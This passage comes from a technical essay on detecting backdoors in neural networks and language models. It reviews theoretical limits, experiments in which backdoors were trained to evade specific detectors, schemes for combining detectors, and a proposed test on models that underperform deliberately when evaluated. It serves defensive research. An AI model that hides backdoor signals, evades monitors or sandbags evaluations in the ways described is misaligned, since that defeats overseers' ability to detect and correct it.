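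ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that change the model's output on far fewer than one input in eight billion. The software-engineer trigger is far more common than that, so the theorem does not guarantee that a defender would catch it, though a defender still might.

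The general method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions, a fast defence exists for that class. They also show that an artificial class of random functions can have a fast defence even though no fast algorithm can learn it.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues flag an input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

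Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so all leaves at least that deep together receive at most 0.1% of inputs. If a backdoor changes no more than about one input in a trillion, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger almost never reaches such a leaf in the original tree, so it nearly always reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender needs only the path that one input takes, not a trusted set or a second model.

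This is encouraging for detectors that examine how a model reaches its answer, but an example by Thomas Read in the same paper shows how they can fail. The example is a logical formula built from simple gates, with a backdoor that exactly one input triggers. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of incoming signals at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that checked each gate for a rare combination would find nothing, even on the trigger.

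Co-activation graphs could miss a backdoor like the one in this example, because every local combination can be common even though the overall behaviour is extremely rare. One possible remedy is to rewrite the formula. With 20 input variables, a logically equivalent version contains a part that is active on only about one input in 500,000, and the trigger activates it. A good SAE might similarly re-express a neural network's activations in a way that exposes the rare event, but nobody has shown that it would. The other possible remedy is to compare the model with a reference model. The original formula has a single gate and the backdoored one has dozens, so a defender with both would notice the change at once.

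### What a worst-case theorem implies

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient method can detect, whether it examines the whole model or a single triggered input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and work by Christiano and colleagues together show this.

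Therefore, no practical detector can be guaranteed to work for every possible model and attacker. A developer who claims a guarantee for a detector based on a dependency graph must be assuming something about how the backdoor was inserted, and should state that assumption.

The theorems concern worst-case backdoors, which somebody has to construct deliberately. They do not imply that backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable, and many detectors catch the backdoors that researchers train in the usual way. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but it warns that trained networks are already hard to understand, so a hidden behaviour could be obscure in a looser sense without anyone planning it.

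A defender may also know more than the theorems assume. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, detection is easy for anyone who has the secret information used to build the backdoor. When the adversary is the training process, a developer might get a similar advantage from the training data and earlier checkpoints, which is another reason to keep both.

The positive results apply less well to that adversary. A model that deceives its examiners would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger is not random. Training a new model on its answers might also reproduce the problem, since training created it. Christiano and colleagues think that defences based on a model's internal mechanism could do better here, because the process a model uses to decide whether it is being tested may be active on few ordinary inputs, but they have few examples of such defences.

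### Detectors tested on concealed backdoors

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani trained Gemma 2 2B to keep a simple backdoor while hiding it from Mahalanobis detectors spread over eight layers. The table compares AUROCs on this model with those on a model that has the same trigger but was not trained to hide it.

| Detector | Was the concealment aimed at it? | Ordinary backdoor | Concealed backdoor |
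|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No, but closely related | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | No | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | No | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four detectors look for unusual activations, while functional attribution checks whether an input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs. Its perfect score shows that a backdoor hidden from an activation-based detector can still be detected by a weight-based one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test functional attribution against an attacker trying to evade it, so we don't know whether it would still work in that case. They also concealed only one backdoor in one model.

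The Mahalanobis result is the most relevant to dependency graphs because that detector uses the covariance between activations within each layer. Its AUROC fell to 0.660, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered test prompt. At least in this model, the attacker could hide much of the statistical pattern without weakening the backdoor.

*TED-LaST* tests TED on image classifiers with two backdoors designed to make triggered and clean images hard to separate. TED's F1 score ranged from 60% to 95%. In the worst case, its precision was 92.5%, which together with the F1 score of 60% implies that it caught only about 45% of the triggered images. The researchers changed the detector to compare each image only with trusted images of its predicted class and to give more weight to layers where the classes were well separated. The revised detector's F1 score ranged from 93% to 98%.

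Those backdoors were aimed at activation-based detection in general. The researchers also combined known forms of concealment into harder tests, but did not train a backdoor specifically against the repaired detector. The same problem affects HTell, a detector for image classifiers in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026). Its developers trained 560 backdoored models to evade it, using two approaches that both partly succeeded. Measuring at an earlier layer restored much of the detection rate, but the concealment was aimed at the original layer, and an attacker who expected the change might have done better.

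Haselhorst and colleagues did try to hide a backdoor from their own detector, which fine-tunes a clean model to match the suspect model's activations and looks for prompts where the two still differ. They used the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and tried two versions of the concealment at three strengths. The table shows how often the backdoor worked when triggered, and where prompts about Harry Potter ranked among the 518 groups of prompts.

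| Strength | Version 1: backdoor works | Version 1: rank | Version 2: backdoor works | Version 2: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Concealment clearly made the backdoor less reliable, but the claim that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is too strong. In version 2 at strength 10, the group fell out of the top 5% while the backdoor still worked almost half the time. An attacker who could make five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. The ranks also do not change steadily as strength increases, which suggests they are noisy. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

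*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the attacker trained against the exact detector in use. The detector measures how often a language model accepts the words that a small draft model proposes, and flags a drop as a sign of a backdoor. With mild concealment, the backdoor stayed fully effective, but the detector kept most of its performance, with an AUROC of 0.920. Stronger concealment pushed detection towards chance, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, to 23%, then 6%, and finally zero.

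### What may be costly to hide

*SpecGuard*'s result arises because its detector responds to changes in the model's output, which the attacker wants to cause. The attacker can therefore hide the signal only by giving up some of the intended behaviour. Internal detectors don't automatically have this protection, because many different patterns of activation can produce the same output.

A dependency graph might be somewhat protected against such attackers, because the behaviour still needs a path from the cue to the output. An attacker can change where the path runs or how strong each link looks, but cannot remove the path without losing the behaviour.

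This argument shows that a path exists, but a particular graph may not contain it. The path may run through ordinary connections, as Gaperon's language triggers partly do, or through the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. It may also consist of many weak links. In the earlier calculation, about 180 inputs were enough to detect a phi of 0.22 between two features. If ten pairs of features shared that dependence equally, detecting any one of them would take about 18,000 inputs. Adding up all ten would reduce this to about 1,800, if the researcher knew which ten to add and their sampling errors were independent. The network-based statistic could therefore be more useful against an adversary than methods that test edges one at a time.

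An adversary should find it harder to evade a detector based on interventions than one based on correlations. But if several paths can each produce the behaviour, blocking one may change little. A defender would sometimes have to block several together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of paths.

The defender can also keep some things secret. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the attacker knows their method but not the defender's prompts or random seed. Keeping the SAE's training seed secret might similarly help a defender who uses graphs. SAEs trained with different seeds find partly different features, so an attacker could not know in advance exactly which graph the defender will build. Whether concealment against one SAE carries over to another is untested.

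### Combining detectors

Detectors that fail for different reasons can compensate for each other's errors, but the benefit depends on how the defender combines them. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of triggered inputs and wrongly flag 5% of normal ones, and their errors are independent. If the defender rejects any input that either detector flags, the pair misses only 4% of triggered inputs but wrongly rejects 9.75% of normal ones. If the defender rejects only inputs that both flag, wrongful rejections fall to 0.25%, but the pair misses 36% of triggered inputs.

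| Rule | Triggered inputs caught | Normal inputs flagged | Caught if the attacker fully evades one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector objects | 96% | 9.75% | 81% |
| Flag only if both object | 64% | 0.25% | 4% |

Requiring both detectors to agree before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms, but an attacker then needs to evade only one. Raising an alarm when either detector fires forces the attacker to evade both, but causes more false alarms.

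Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest a two-stage check that runs functional attribution only on inputs that a faster monitor flags. This follows the "both" rule, so an attacker can get past the check by evading the faster monitor alone. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of the concealed triggers would require a Mahalanobis monitor to flag about 86% of normal inputs, and TED about 40%. Running functional attribution on a random sample of the unflagged inputs as well would make it riskier for an attacker to rely on evading the monitor.

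A dependency graph is worth adding to a combination of detectors only if it fails on different cases from the others. That is doubtful for a graph built from the same activations as a Mahalanobis detector, but more plausible for one built from interventions or weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how much their method's errors differ from those of activation-based detectors, and there appears to be no comparable measurement for graphs.

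### What a convincing test would include

No published study appears to have tested a dependency-graph detector on language models against an adversary who was aiming at it. A convincing test would need several things:

- **An adversary who knows the method.** In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), the researchers assume that a dishonest model provider knows exactly how the inspector will compare models. For a graph detector, the adversary should know how the defender chooses features, scores edges and sets the threshold. Only the random seed and the test inputs should stay secret.
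- **Several strengths of concealment.** The researchers should report detection alongside the backdoor's success rate and the model's normal performance at each strength.
- **Clean models with the same concealment training.** Without them, the detector might be recognising the side effects of concealment, and it would then miss an ordinary backdoor or flag a harmless model.
- **A comparison with single features.** One adversary should hide changes in the average activity of each feature, and another should also hide changes in the edges. If the graph detects the first kind of backdoor when single-feature methods fail, dependencies contain information that averages do not. The second kind would show how much it costs to remove that information.
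- **Varied and numerous backdoors.** These should include fixed phrases, contextual triggers and simple backdoors with no concealment. Abad and colleagues found that a defence which copes with hard cases can still fail on easy ones. Numbers matter too, because a detector that catches all of 20 concealed backdoors could still have a true miss rate of about 14%.
- **Another round after every repair.** If the researchers change the layer, the features or the threshold in response to a successful attack, the adversary should get to train against the new version.

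A model that behaves differently when examined needs a separate test, because it may evade the detector even if nobody has hidden anything in its weights. Researchers could train models to underperform deliberately only when a prompt looks like an evaluation, then build one graph of feature dependencies from obvious test questions and another from the same questions set in realistic work. The detector should not be given labels showing which models were trained this way. Researchers should also run the comparison on harmless models, because a change of setting will alter their graphs too.
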